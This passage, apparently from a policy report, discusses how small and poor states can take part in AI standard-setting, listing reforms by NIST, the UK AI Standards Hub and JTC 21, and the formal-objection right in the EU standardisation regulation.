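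But two rich countries are enough to cause this problem, and they were involved from the start. Stakeholders also push for vague texts. Hallensleben said that many of them prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements", and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. Adding Lesotho to the committee would do little to increase or reduce this pressure.

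Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should leave the newest questions to faster bodies, such as MLCommons and government AI institutes, and standardise what is already well established. This would make standards quicker to use, but it would move the most important choices to bodies where small and poor states have fewer seats. ISO would then have to insist that those bodies publish their drafts and take comments from outsiders.

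### Reforms so far

Several bodies have tried to widen participation without giving everyone a seat.

| Reform | What happened |
|---|---|
| NIST's "zero drafts" and the UK's AI Standards Hub, which collect outside comments on early texts for the committees | Some civil society groups doubt that anything short of full membership brings real influence |
| JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, set up in January 2023 | Ten newsletters by early 2026, about 500 subscribers, and proposals that only members can read |
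| A public overview of JTC 21's projects, from autumn 2024 | Outsiders can see what is in progress, but not who is drafting it |
| Access to harmonised standards after the 2024 ruling | Covers finished, cited texts, for people in the EU |
| The Ombudswoman's suggestions of November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

Kerry proposed some cheaper steps in 2024. Standards bodies could offer read-only access to texts of public interest, such as SC 42's risk management standard, and publish fuller summaries and more information about who takes part. They could also set up intermediary organisations to collect views from people who will never attend a meeting. For Vanuatu, an intermediary that asked people three questions a year about AI, in Bislama, might be more useful than a membership the country couldn't use.

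In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The 2012 regulation lets a member state object formally to a harmonised standard after its citation if it thinks the standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A small state such as Malta can use this right without an expert in the drafting group or allies in the vote, so small members have good reason to check that the new text keeps it.
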